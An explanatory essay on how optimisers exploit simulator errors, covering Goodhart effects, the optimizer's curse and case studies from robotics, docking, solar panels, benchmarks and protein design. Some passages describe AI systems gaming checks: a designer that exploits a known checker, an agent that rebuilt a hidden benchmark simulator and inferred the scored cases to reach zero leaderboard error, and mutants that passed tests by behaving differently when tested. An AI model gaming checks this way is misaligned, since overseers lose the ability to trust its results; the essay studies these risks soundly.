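As the search grows, both the true quality of the best-scoring design and the overestimate in its score increase. More searching is still worthwhile here, but it is dangerous to treat the score as the true quality. Suppose a design needs a true quality of 3 to work, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.62. An engineer who knows that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 might put the risk of failure at 11%. The risk is actually about 59%, because mediocre designs with lucky errors are much more common than excellent designs.

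Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst combines each score with a prior estimate of how good such designs usually are, which in this example means multiplying every score by 0.8. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, points out that somebody has to supply the probabilities. The scores alone can't provide them, because their spread would also be 1.12 if quality had a standard deviation of 0.5 and error a standard deviation of 1. In that case the right multiplier would be 0.2, and the best of a million designs would be worth only 1.09. Rerunning the simulator usually repeats the same error on the same design, so somebody has to build and measure some of the designs to tell which case applies.

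### Rare, large errors

The example depends on errors following a bell curve, where very large ones almost never happen. They are still rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, but not negligible.

Suppose everything else stays the same, but one design in 1,000 also triggers a glitch that inflates its score by at least 1. The inflation exceeds 10 in one glitched design out of 100, and 100 in one out of 10,000. A search through 1,000 designs will contain about one glitch, usually a small one, and roughly nine times in ten the winner is still an ordinary design worth about 2.9. A search through a million designs will contain about 1,000 glitches, and the largest typically adds about 40 to the score. No ordinary design scores much above 5, so the winner is almost certainly glitched, and its true quality averages less than 0.1, only slightly better than a design picked at random.

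Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider the average true quality of all designs that score above a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average falls back to that of an unselected design. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a power-law tail thicker than quality's, higher scores among the top scores even go with lower quality.

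Kwa and colleagues were writing about language models, which developers train to get high scores from a learned scoring model. They sampled the scores of a few scoring models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is little evidence about the errors of physics simulators. An unstable numerical solution can return almost any number, so simulators of molecules or air may well have some heavy-tailed errors.

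Light tails also don't protect against this if error depends on quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that their assumption of independence probably fails in practice. Suppose a simulator is exact for designs of quality above 1 but has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2 for all the others. Among designs that score above 5, the bad and mediocre ones outnumber the excellent ones by about 19,000 to one. This only requires poor designs to be harder to simulate, which is plausible if many of them are strange shapes.

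### Errors that a search can climb

So far, we have treated search as choosing from a list of designs, each with its own random error. An optimiser usually changes a design step by step and keeps the changes that raise the score. A simulator's error is typically a fixed function of the design, and similar designs have similar errors, so the optimiser can raise the score step by step by increasing the error in the design's favour, just as it can by improving the design.

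The aluminium bracket shows how large this effect can be. As described earlier, the simplest elements make it look too stiff by a factor of 1 + ½(a/h)², where a is the length of an element and h the thickness of the bar. Suppose an optimiser has to make the bracket as light as possible by thinning it, provided only that it sags at most 3 mm under 100 newtons. By the beam formula, the thinnest acceptable bracket is 4.57 mm thick.

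With ten elements of 10 mm each, the program overstates the stiffness of the original 5 mm bracket by a factor of 3. This error grows as the bar gets thinner, so the optimiser keeps thinning it until it reaches 1.8 mm, where the factor is almost 17. The simulated sag is just within 3 mm, but the formula gives about 50 mm. An engineer who had measured the error on the original bracket and allowed for a factor of 3 would still have greatly underestimated the sag. With 80 elements, the same optimiser stops at 4.51 mm and the true sag is 3.1 mm, which a modest safety margin would cover.

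*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses Manheim and Garrabrant's names for these two situations. In regressional Goodhart, the score is an imperfect guide to quality, and Bayesian correction is enough. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the design out of the range where score and quality are correlated. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because there may be no sign of a problem until the search leaves that range.

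Optimisers seem to favour designs that exploit a simulator's errors. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) recounts a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly. One reason to expect this is that a good simulator leaves little room for real improvement once a design is near the physical limit, whereas the gains from exploiting an error may have no such limit. Researchers have documented many exploits of this kind in robotics and elsewhere.

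None of this requires the optimiser to know that it is using a simulator.

### A designer that knows the checker

An AI system that can reason about its task might also understand how the simulator works, and might aim to get its design passed whether or not the design is sound. *Embedded Agency* and others call this adversarial Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how heavy optimisation against a learned score affects quality, left this case out because the models of the time weren't capable enough to do it. It warned that the patterns it found might break down once models could.

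Suppose a simulator error affects one design in a billion. A passive search through a million designs will probably miss it, and a step-by-step search will find it only if the scores lead there. A designer that knows the error exists can produce an affected design directly. The simulator's false-pass rate on earlier designs, which came from people or a simpler optimiser, therefore sets no upper limit on the rate for this designer's work.

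The designer can also produce a design that actually meets every stated criterion but fails in some respect that the simulation doesn't cover. Bayesian correction won't help with this, since the score was accurate. Checks that the designer can't predict are more useful, as are measurements of the built object that cover more than its intended function.

### Remedies within simulation

A common remedy in robotics is to train the controller on many versions of the simulator with randomly varied parameters, so that it can't rely on one exact value of friction. Muratore and colleagues did this in 2019, and their controllers worked on the real devices in most cases.

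According to Muratore and colleagues' review, evaluation time grows exponentially with the number of randomised parameters, and too much variation can stop a controller from learning anything. Randomisation also protects only against errors that some combination of parameters can represent. For example, no value of the stiffness E will make a crack grow in a program that has no equation for cracks. The pole on its cart was harder for every controller than the ball, and Muratore and colleagues suspected that the cause was effects the simulator left out, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. Their estimate of the bias assumes that reality lies within the simulated range, which they say nobody can guarantee for a real device.

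Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, warn that a controller tuned to one more accurate model may transfer less well, because it specialises in that model, including its remaining omissions. They instead adjusted the range of random parameters according to how well the resulting controllers performed on the real robot. This works without a precise model, but it requires physical tests, which simulation alone would avoid.

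Another remedy is to lower the score of any design whose simulation seems uncertain, for instance because several simulators give different results for it. This should help when the simulator's errors fall where the estimated uncertainty is high. But the uncertainty estimate also has errors, and the search will now favour designs whose simulated results are wrong but seem certain. The coarse-mesh program gives the same answer for the 1.8 mm bracket every time, so repeated runs would suggest no uncertainty.

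Designers can also keep the search close to the validation domain, where the simulator has been compared with measurements, but some ways of enforcing this can fail. Developers of language models often penalise KL divergence, which measures how much a system's overall mix of outputs differs from its original mix. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while keeping this divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

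In the earlier example, glitches inflate the score by more than 1,000 in one design out of a billion. A generator that produced such a design once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average score by at least 1 at a divergence of about 0.013. Using the same divergence to make all its designs slightly better would raise the average score by less than 0.2. The penalty is averaged over all outputs, so an occasional absurd design adds little to it.

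A rule that rejects each individual design outside the tested range doesn't have this loophole. But someone has to decide where the range ends, and the rule excludes many of the unfamiliar designs that people wanted an AI system to find.

The last option is to search less hard. In the example with glitches, the top scorer among a million designs was almost worthless. Suppose the designer instead picks at random from the designs that score above 4. About 173 of these 260 or so are ordinary designs with an average true quality of 3.4, so two picks in three would be good. Kwa and colleagues also note that a score with an upper limit prevents the catastrophic result. A pass criterion already works as such a limit if designers stop rewarding anything beyond a pass. The threshold is hard to choose, because a low one wastes good designs and a high one admits mostly glitches. The best value depends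 on how often large errors occur, which nobody knows before building some of the designs. Random choice also doesn't help much against a designer that can fill the list with bad designs that pass.

### What a proof about the model adds

An optimiser can also exploit the gaps between simulated cases. Suppose engineers simulate shaking a part at only 40 and 50 cycles per second. The optimiser could save weight by letting the part resonate violently at 45, which the engineers don't simulate. A mathematical proof that the vibration stays small at every frequency up to 100 cycles per second would leave the optimiser no gap in that range to exploit.

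Guaranteed safe AI, a research proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues put forward in 2024, would use proofs of this kind much more widely. It would require an AI system's output to come with a proof, or something close to one, that the output meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. Like the proof about the ideal bracket, this proof would hold only for the model. In terms of the equation at the start, it would establish the score beyond doubt but would not change the error.

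Proofs are therefore most convincing where the model leaves out very little, as is usual in digital logic. Where it leaves out something important, an optimiser can make matters worse even if every design comes with a valid proof. For example, the metal in a bracket that shakes in an engine can crack at around 100 MPa. A cautious person might have made the bracket 6 mm thick, giving a stress of 83 MPa, and it would probably have lasted. An optimiser that minimises weight and must prove only that the stress stays within 140 MPa will thin the bracket to 4.63 mm, where the stress is exactly 140 MPa. The proof is correct, but the optimiser has removed the spare metal that would have stopped the bracket from cracking, because the model gave that metal no value.

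## What have optimisers done with simulator errors in practice?

Some of the best-known cases of simulator exploitation, in which a search raises its score by exploiting the simulator's errors, come from artificial evolution. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks. His program scored each creature on how well it moved, copied the best ones with random changes, and repeated the process. When Sims selected for swimming, some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this and similar experiments.

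### Energy from a time step

The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each short time step. This creates energy when simulating, for example, a 1 kg weight on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. If the spring is stretched by 0.1 metres and released, it starts with ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules.

Suppose each step lasts 0.01 seconds. The weight starts at rest, so the program leaves it in place for the whole first step. But the spring pulls with 10 newtons, so the program also gives the weight a speed of 0.1 metres per second, which adds ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 joules and brings the total to 0.505 joules. A real weight gains speed only as the spring shortens, so its total energy stays at 0.5 joules.

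Every later step also multiplies the energy by 1 + kh²/m, where k is the stiffness, h the length of the step and m the mass. Here that factor is 1.01, so the energy grows 2.7-fold in one second and about 21,000-fold in ten. With a spring a hundred times softer, the weight swings ten times more slowly and gains only about 10% in ten seconds. This explains why the method worked well for typical motion, and why quick movements of small, light parts produced so much free energy. Shorter steps reduce the gain. A remedy that takes less computation is to update the speed first and then use the new speed to move the weight, which stops the energy of a spring like this one from building up.

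Nick Cheney and colleagues later met a related problem with simulated soft robots. Their simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the search produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a cell at the bottom could sink into the ground before the program detected the contact and pushed it out. If that push acts like a spring, a cell that sinks ten times as deep gets a hundred times as much energy. The pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

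Other exploits relied on the limits of computer arithmetic or gaps in a formula. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier, and some got nearly perfect scores almost at once. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, like a mileage counter, and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

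William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point. The account of the search doesn't give the energy formula, but one common type fails this way because its attraction grows without limit at very short distances while its repulsion does not. The physicists who supplied the formula patched it, but the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

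Some of the stories Lehman and colleagues tell do not involve simulator errors. When Sims scored creatures on their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would fall over too, so the fault was in the pass criterion, and a more accurate simulator would not have helped.

### Checkerboards

Topology optimisation decides which parts of a structure should contain material. A program divides the available space into elements, often squares, and looks for the stiffest arrangement that fills, say, half of them. Early results often contained patches in which solid and empty squares alternated like a chessboard. Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund showed in 1995 that these patches came from an error in the elements. Some researchers had taken the patches for an efficient fine-grained structure.

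The solid squares in such a patch touch only at their corners. A corner has no area, so any real force passing through it would cause infinite stress. But finite-element programs connect elements at their nodes, which include the corners, so a simulated corner can carry the whole force.

Suppose someone stretches the patch evenly by 0.1%. With the simplest four-cornered elements, each solid square also stretches evenly by 0.1%, and the forces from the two solid squares that meet at a corner cancel exactly. The patch therefore stores half as much energy as solid metal would, which makes it half as stiff. The same is true for stretching in any direction and for shearing.

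A structure made with half the material can be at most half as stiff as solid metal, and real structures reach that limit only for some loads. Parallel bars, for example, are half as stiff as solid metal along their length but have no stiffness across it. In the simulator, the checkerboard reaches the limit in every direction, so it scores especially well where a part has to resist several kinds of load.

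Repeating the optimisation on a finer mesh doesn't help, because the program can produce a finer checkerboard with the same false stiffness. Engineers can expose the error by dividing each square of the finished design into many smaller elements. The simulated metal can then deform sharply near the corners, and the calculated stiffness keeps falling as the elements shrink.

The usual remedy is a filter, which replaces each element's density with an average over its neighbourhood before the program calculates the stiffness. Averaging over blocks of three by three elements turns a checkerboard into an almost even grey, with densities of 5/9 and 4/9. These programs also commonly make stiffness proportional to the cube of density, to discourage half-dense material. The grey patch then has at most about 13% of the stiffness of solid metal instead of 50%, so the optimiser no longer gains by choosing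 it. The elements still contain their error, but the filter keeps the search away from designs that benefit from it. It also rules out useful detail finer than the filter's width.

### Docking scores

Unlike the stories above, the evidence from docking, a quick way to estimate whether a molecule binds to a protein, includes counts. Docking programs use simple scoring formulas. *We Should At Least Be Able To Design Molecules That Dock Well* (Cieplinski, Danel and colleagues, 2020) describes the formula in SMINA, a popular program, as a weighted sum of five terms. Three measure how closely the atoms of the molecule and the protein pack together, one rewards contact between water-repelling parts, and one rewards hydrogen bonds.

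Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, using a different program. Scores near the top of the ranking improved steadily as the library grew. The very best scores improved faster than the rest, but inspection showed that these molecules ranked so highly because of faults in the scoring. For the σ2 receptor, the program had a hydrogen atom in the wrong position in over 98% of the top 100 molecules. For another protein, the main fault was that the program accepted strained shapes that a real molecule would resist. Such artefacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

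Like the rare glitches described earlier, these faults matter more as the search grows. In a simplified example from the same study, a fault places one molecule in 100,000 at the top of the ranking, and a laboratory can test only the top 100. These artefacts make up 10 of the 100 tested molecules if the library holds a million, and all 100 if it holds a billion. Lyu and colleagues suggest instead choosing 20 molecules from each of five bands of rank, from the top 100 down to the top million. In their model of large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts among the chosen molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

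Shoichet and other collaborators then tried to identify the artefacts by rescoring top molecules with a second method, in *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024). According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a blog post about the work, they made and tested 128 very high-scoring molecules against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme. None of the 39 molecules that the second method had flagged as likely artefacts was active at 200 micromolar, compared with 51 of the other 89. In screens against other proteins, the second method flagged 7% to 19% of the top-ranked molecules.

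Docking larger libraries still seems worthwhile. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports more potent molecules and a higher hit rate among the best-scoring molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, although the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

All these molecules came from fixed lists. A generator can construct new molecules to suit the score, and *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems that do this. Each could have up to 3,000 molecules scored per task. The researchers then ran the 1,335 highest scorers through PoseBusters, a program that checks whether a molecule's position in the pocket is physically plausible, for instance whether its atoms overlap with the protein's. Of these, 55.7% passed every check, compared with 77.3% of 308 known ligands (molecules that bind to their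 proteins) docked with the same program.

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't follow that 44% of the generated molecules were exploits, because nearly a quarter of the real ligands failed too. The real ligands also had an easier test, since each was put back into a protein structure that chemists had determined with that ligand in place. A fairer comparison would be to dock unoptimised molecules into the same pockets as the generated ones.

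The pass rate was lowest, at 42.9%, on tasks that rewarded strong binding to one pocket and weak binding to another. Those tasks score a molecule by the difference between two docking scores, so an error in either can raise the result, which may explain the low pass rate. The study includes no laboratory tests, so it doesn't show how many of the molecules would bind.

### Floating solar panels

In 2026, an AI system at Google went through several rounds in which it exploited errors in a simulator and the errors were then fixed. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, looked for three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that would collect more energy than a flat panel over a midsummer day in Boston. A language model wrote a program that generated a shape, a simulator calculated how much energy the shape would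 collect, and the model then proposed changes to improve the score.

The simulator divides each panel into small cells. At six-minute intervals through the day, it traces a ray from each cell towards the sun and checks whether another panel blocks the ray. Bernardi and colleagues published the original version in 2012. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, found several small errors in it, which Brenner and colleagues corrected.

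The first search found designs that collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung in mid-air. The simulator calculated only light, so it didn't detect this problem. Antigravity identified it and proposed a check that starts from the panels on the ground and moves from panel to panel wherever two share a corner. If the check can't reach every panel, the design receives a heavy penalty.

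The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked with tiny gaps between them. The ray tracer failed to register some of these panels as obstacles, so several panels could collect the same sunlight. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the way the program handled very small distances. Ray tracers commonly ignore any obstacle very close to a ray's starting point, because rounding errors could otherwise make a panel shade itself. A second panel that close would cast no shadow, so the program could count ten times the sunlight that reached a stack of ten. Other designs had panels outside the permitted area, where nothing shaded them.

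After each search, Antigravity and a human expert checked the best designs for violations of physics. Antigravity then changed the simulator or the scoring rules before the next search. The results after these changes are below, with an "open cube" from the 2012 work for comparison.

| Design | Limit on panel area (flat panel = 1) | Energy collected (flat panel = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Open cube, designed by people | 5 | 2.24 |
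| "High Table", two walls and a roof | 3 | 1.99 |
| Cavity open to the south, with a dividing wall | 5 | 2.30 |
| "Tilted Waffle", a dense grid of panels | 20 | 2.29 |

The search's design beat the human design by 2.9% with the same panel area. The High Table may be the more useful result, since it used 40% less material than the open cube and still collected 89% as much energy.

Brenner and colleagues suggest that the waffle did no better than the cavity because tightly packed panels shade one another, which may physically cap the energy they can collect. But the looser limit presumably allows every design that the tighter one does, so the best design under it can't collect less energy than the best under the tighter one, and the last search must have failed to find it.

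The study evaluated all these designs only in the patched simulator, for one day and mostly direct sunlight. A remaining simulator error could easily account for a gain of 2.9%. The patches also have faults. The connection check rejects a panel that a thin post could hold up, and it accepts one that touches its neighbour only at a single corner.

### Rebuilding a hidden simulator

Organisers might hope to prevent exploitation by keeping the simulator secret. The aerospace company Safran tried this for a different purpose in PLAID, a set of tests for learned simulators. In one test, Tensile2D, entrants receive 500 solved examples of how a notched square of material deforms under load, then predict the results for 200 more. Safran withholds the equation relating stress to strain in the material so that nobody can rebuild the simulator and calculate the answers.

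PhysicsX's *How an AI Agent Cracked an Industry Benchmark* (2026) describes how a researcher at the company, which develops learned simulators, asked an AI agent to work on an industry benchmark. The agent wrote its own simulator, guessed an equation, compared the results with the solved examples and revised the guess. It also asked more capable models for advice.

The agent identified one of the five unlabelled material parameters as the stiffness and worked out how the other four determined hardening, the extra stress a material needs to deform further once it has begun to deform permanently. When a fitted constant was an odd value such as 1.0535, the agent took this as a sign that the formula was wrong, since a person would probably have chosen a rounder number. The finished program had errors of around 10⁻⁸ on solved examples the agent had set aside for checking, and it typically ran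 in less than half a second.

The agent also worked out which cases counted towards the public score. An earlier PhysicsX model had a known leaderboard score, but its total error measured against the rebuilt simulator differed from that score by 2.1%. The agent inferred that the leaderboard used only some of the 200 cases and tried subsets that an organiser might plausibly choose. After 85 attempts it settled on the even-numbered cases. PhysicsX then submitted the rebuilt simulator's answers, and the leaderboard showed an error of zero.

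A copy this accurate probably reproduces the original's errors as well as its equations. Safran supplies the mesh, and the error from a mesh is normally far larger than 10⁻⁸, so the copy has to reproduce that error to match so closely. An AI designer with such a copy could privately search for designs that pass only because of the errors and submit the best one, so the people running the official check would see only a single design that passed.

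This is PhysicsX's own account of a fairly simple two-dimensional problem, and nobody used the copy to get a bad design approved. The solved examples also gave the displacement and stress throughout the material, whereas a checker that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives at most one bit of information per design, which should make it much harder to copy. PhysicsX expects that benchmarks will need more complex and expensive simulations to remain useful.

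### How common and how visible are exploits?

These cases show that optimisers exploit simulators, but most can't show how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing strange happened. But exploits are also underreported, because researchers often fix such bugs without mentioning them and can mistake an unnoticed exploit for a success.

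Even the docking counts are hard to interpret. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that chemists tested 1,293 high-ranking molecules against AmpC and found 247 true inhibitors. The other 1,046 include ordinary scoring errors as well as exploits, and the count doesn't separate the two.

Obvious exploits, such as solar panels that float or carbon atoms that all occupy the same point, are probably overrepresented in collections like this one because they make better stories. The collection is therefore weak evidence that exploits are usually easy to see and so do little harm.

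Several of the cases above were harder to recognise. Researchers could see the checkerboards and still mistook them for a discovery. The shape of an aircraft cable doesn't show that a number has rolled over to zero, and Feldt became suspicious only because the scores were too good. A controller that triggered the fault less often might have got a believable score. Simonyan and colleagues inspected generated molecules by hand and saw no unusual artefacts, although many of the top scorers failed the automatic checks. This may be partly because they inspected the molecules' chemical structure, while PoseBusters also checked how the molecules sat in the pocket.

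Fixing the visible exploits can also leave less visible ones in place. Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Charles Ofria in which this happened. Ofria studied small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway.

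The test environment always used the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied faster everywhere else. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs, like those in the normal environment. The programs that survived this version only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

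## How often do AI designs that pass in simulation work when they are built?

Few studies measure this rate, because researchers have to build every design that passed and report the failures too. Nehme and colleagues did this in RoboBuilder, the study of small robots mentioned earlier. None of the designs that passed in their first simulator worked when built. After they used measurements to improve the simulator, about two thirds of the passing designs worked.

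### The robots and the pass criterion

In RoboBuilder, an agent designs a robot from a stock of about 3,000 construction-toy pieces, including motors and battery boxes, and writes a list of timed motor commands for it. The robot has to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a ramp, a gap, a seesaw or a rope, each with three levels of difficulty. The robot has no sensors, so it can't correct its course if a wheel slips.

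The four coding agents were Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each attempted all 30 combinations of obstacle and level, with 30 simulations for each combination. If none passed, the agent got 30 more and could add a 3D-printed part of its own design.

To pass, the simulated robot must reach the goal within a time limit and stay upright there for five seconds. It must do this in three runs: one as planned, one with the start shifted by 1 mm, and one with the commands 50 milliseconds late. The physical test is more lenient because the robot needs to succeed only once in up to three tries.

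### Fifteen passes, no crossings

The first simulator used public data about the parts, plus estimates. Fifteen designs passed. The team built all of them and ran them 44 times in total, but none crossed its obstacle. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears came out of mesh and loads shifted on slopes.

Opus 5.5, which had the job of improving the simulator, then asked for bench tests. In one, a pin that holds two beams together by friction resisted a twist of about 4.5 newton-millimetres, but the simulator used 24.5. With a 10-gram weight hanging from a horizontal beam, the joint would therefore give way with the weight about 46 mm from the pin instead of 250 mm (ignoring the weight of the beam). In another test, a car on a tilting board slid at 23 degrees facing one way and at 15 degrees facing another. Those angles give friction coefficients of about 0.42 and 0.27,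 so no single coefficient would have been right for both directions.

Opus 5.5 also compared videos of the real runs with the simulations. It recalibrated parts of the simulator, such as the strength of the pin, and added physics that the simulator had lacked, including gears that slip when loosely built, chains that skip teeth and a battery whose voltage drops under load.

The improved simulator gave the right outcome for 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 that Opus 5.5 had set aside for validation. But those ten had also influenced which changes Opus 5.5 kept, so they were not physical holdout tests, meaning real tests whose results nobody used to tune the simulator or choose the design. The robots that the four agents designed next provided a better test.

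### Two passes in three

The agents passed 86 of their 120 tasks in the improved simulator. The team built a robot for each pass, and 57 of the 86 crossed.

| Level | Tasks | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Share of passes that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 | 66% |

The false-pass rate was therefore 34% overall and 58% at level 3, the hardest level. The level-3 figure comes from only 19 robots, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The formula for the false-pass rate predicts a rise with difficulty, since fewer candidates are likely to be sound at the harder levels.

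The agents revised their designs until one passed in simulation, up to 60 times per task. This kind of search favours designs that the simulator overrates, which helps explain why the result was only 66% even though the simulator was correct about 35 of 38 runs.

Robots stalled at a step or a wall, fell off, tipped over or got stuck hanging under the rope. Some of these failures came from assembly problems, such as lopsided construction and gears fitted too tightly, rather than from the simulator. Nehme and colleagues built each design only once, so they can't separate a bad design from a bad build. At levels 1 and 2, 68% of single tries succeeded. If each try had independently had a 68% chance of success, about 97% of the robots would have crossed at least once in three tries, but only 73% did. Most of the robots that failed must have had a fault that lasted from one try to the next, rather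 than bad luck.

Robots with more pieces were more likely to fail. When a robot that crossed was paired at random with one that didn't, the one that crossed had fewer pieces about two-thirds of the time. The agents had no incentive to use fewer pieces. Half of the designs that passed used 114 pieces or more, and a typical one had 2.6 times as many pieces as the robot that passed the same task with the fewest.

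Opus 5.5 fitted the simulator before competing in it, so it could have learned the simulator's weak points and exploited them. That should have given it a higher false-pass rate than the other agents. Of its designs that passed in simulation, 15 of 24 worked when built, compared with 42 of 62 for the other agents. The difference is well within chance, so the results show no sign of exploitation.

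The study provides less evidence about sound designs that the simulator rejected, because the team didn't build designs that failed in simulation. The exceptions are four robots that each had to cross all ten level-1 obstacles. The team ran these on every course, including those the robots had failed in simulation. Of the 40 combinations of robot and course, 19 succeeded in simulation and 19 in reality, but not the same 19. Two of the four robots crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation, so the simulator had wrongly rejected at least two combinations.

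The 66% also covers only designs as they were when they first passed. The agents then tried to make robots as light or as fast as possible, which took 11,689 simulations, compared with 3,538 for the original passes. Depending on the agent, the typical light version weighed 30% to 48% less than the design it started from. These robots were optimised more than any others, so they are the most likely to owe their scores to simulator errors. The team built only one of them, a light robot by Sonnet 5.5 that was filmed for a task the agent had otherwise failed, and it didn't cross.

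### A second attempt

Eighteen of the robots that failed in reality were at levels 1 and 2. The team sent each failed robot back to the agent that designed it, with videos of the real attempts and tools for comparing them with the simulation. The agent could make a small change to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the change made the failed robot fail in simulation too. The redesign had to pass the usual test, and then at least three of five further simulations with randomly varied motor strength, timing and other uncertain values.

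One of Opus 5.5's robots had spoked wheels that climbed over bumps in simulation but spun against them in reality. The agent lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, which made the simulated wheels spin too. It then replaced the wheels with a different kind of legged wheel, and the new robot crossed the bumps.

The agent found redesigns that passed for 17 of the 18 failures. The team built all 17, and 13 worked. This raised the share of level-1 and level-2 passes that worked in reality from 73% to 93%.

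It is unclear how much the videos and the corrected simulators contributed to the rise from 73% to 93%. A second attempt with the same 73% chance of success would also have raised the total to 93%, because 73% of the remaining 27% is about 20%. The tasks that failed were probably harder than average, so an agent without the videos might have done worse on them. But Nehme and colleagues had no comparison group that redesigned without the videos and corrected simulators. They also didn't test the corrected simulators on other robots' failures. Each agent redesigned for the course on which its robot had just failed, so the 93% measures recovery from a known failure. A new design for a new obstacle would probably do less well.

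### Protein binders

Researchers have built far more AI-designed proteins than AI-designed robots. A binder is a small protein meant to stick to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. Designers usually check a binder with a structure-prediction model such as AlphaFold, which takes the sequences of both proteins, predicts how they fit together and estimates its own error. Such a model is a simulator trained mainly on measured protein structures, and it doesn't calculate a binding energy as the free-energy methods do.

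*ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the pass criteria that several groups use. One set requires that the lowest predicted error between the two proteins is below 1.5 ångströms (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the size of an atom), that confidence in the binder's own fold is high, and that the predicted complex is within 2.5 ångströms of the intended one.

Before AI methods, generally fewer than 1% of designed binders worked, and for some targets fewer than 0.01%, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Recent methods do much better. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target.

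*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025) compares computed scores with laboratory results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets. The best single score was ipSAE, which combines the predicted errors between the two proteins into one number. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE, an older, commonly used score. Average precision measures how near the top of a ranking the true binders are. It is calculated by finding the share of binders among the designs ranked at or above each binder, then averaging those shares. If a list has two binders, ranked first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of binders in the whole list.

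*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports results for 3,532 designs from this collection, of which 391 (11%) bound. AlphaFold 3's ipSAE had an average precision of 0.55, and a combination of three newer predictors reached 0.66. The scores clearly help identify binders, but a laboratory that relies on them will still make many proteins that don't bind.

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, then used the three predictors in a large test of two of the company's models. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran public design programs, and delivered ranked lists of 30 designs. Two outside laboratories made every design without knowing its rank, and 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound. That total excludes another 120 designs whose target clumped together during the tests. Of the designs ranked first, 49% bound, compared with 39% of the top ten and 28%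 of the full lists.

The results varied widely between targets. Of 90 designs against the receptor TREM2, 72 bound, while none of the 90 against MBP, a bacterial protein that carries the sugar maltose, did. The computed scores barely predicted these differences. The median score was between 0.68 and 0.70 for the three least successful targets, including MBP, and 0.72 for two targets with many binders. Among the designs that bound, the scores also correlated only weakly with binding strength (rank correlation 0.16).

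The scores may be more useful than this suggests, because the models had already filtered out most low-scoring candidates. A predictor looks less informative when only its highest-scoring designs are tested in the laboratory. *AI-enabled discovery and biochemical optimization of minibinders targeting cancer cell-surface proteins* found a clear correlation between better scores and success for three related targets, although success rates for those targets also varied widely.

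A protein can fail before it binds, for instance because cells don't produce it or it clumps. Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, studied 614 designed proteins that only had to fold and stay dissolved as single molecules. Prediction models separated the successes from the failures only moderately well. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* reanalysed two open competitions, with 11,984 and 603 designs, and found that sequence features, such as a tendency to stay unfolded, were associated with success in ways that structural scores didn't capture.

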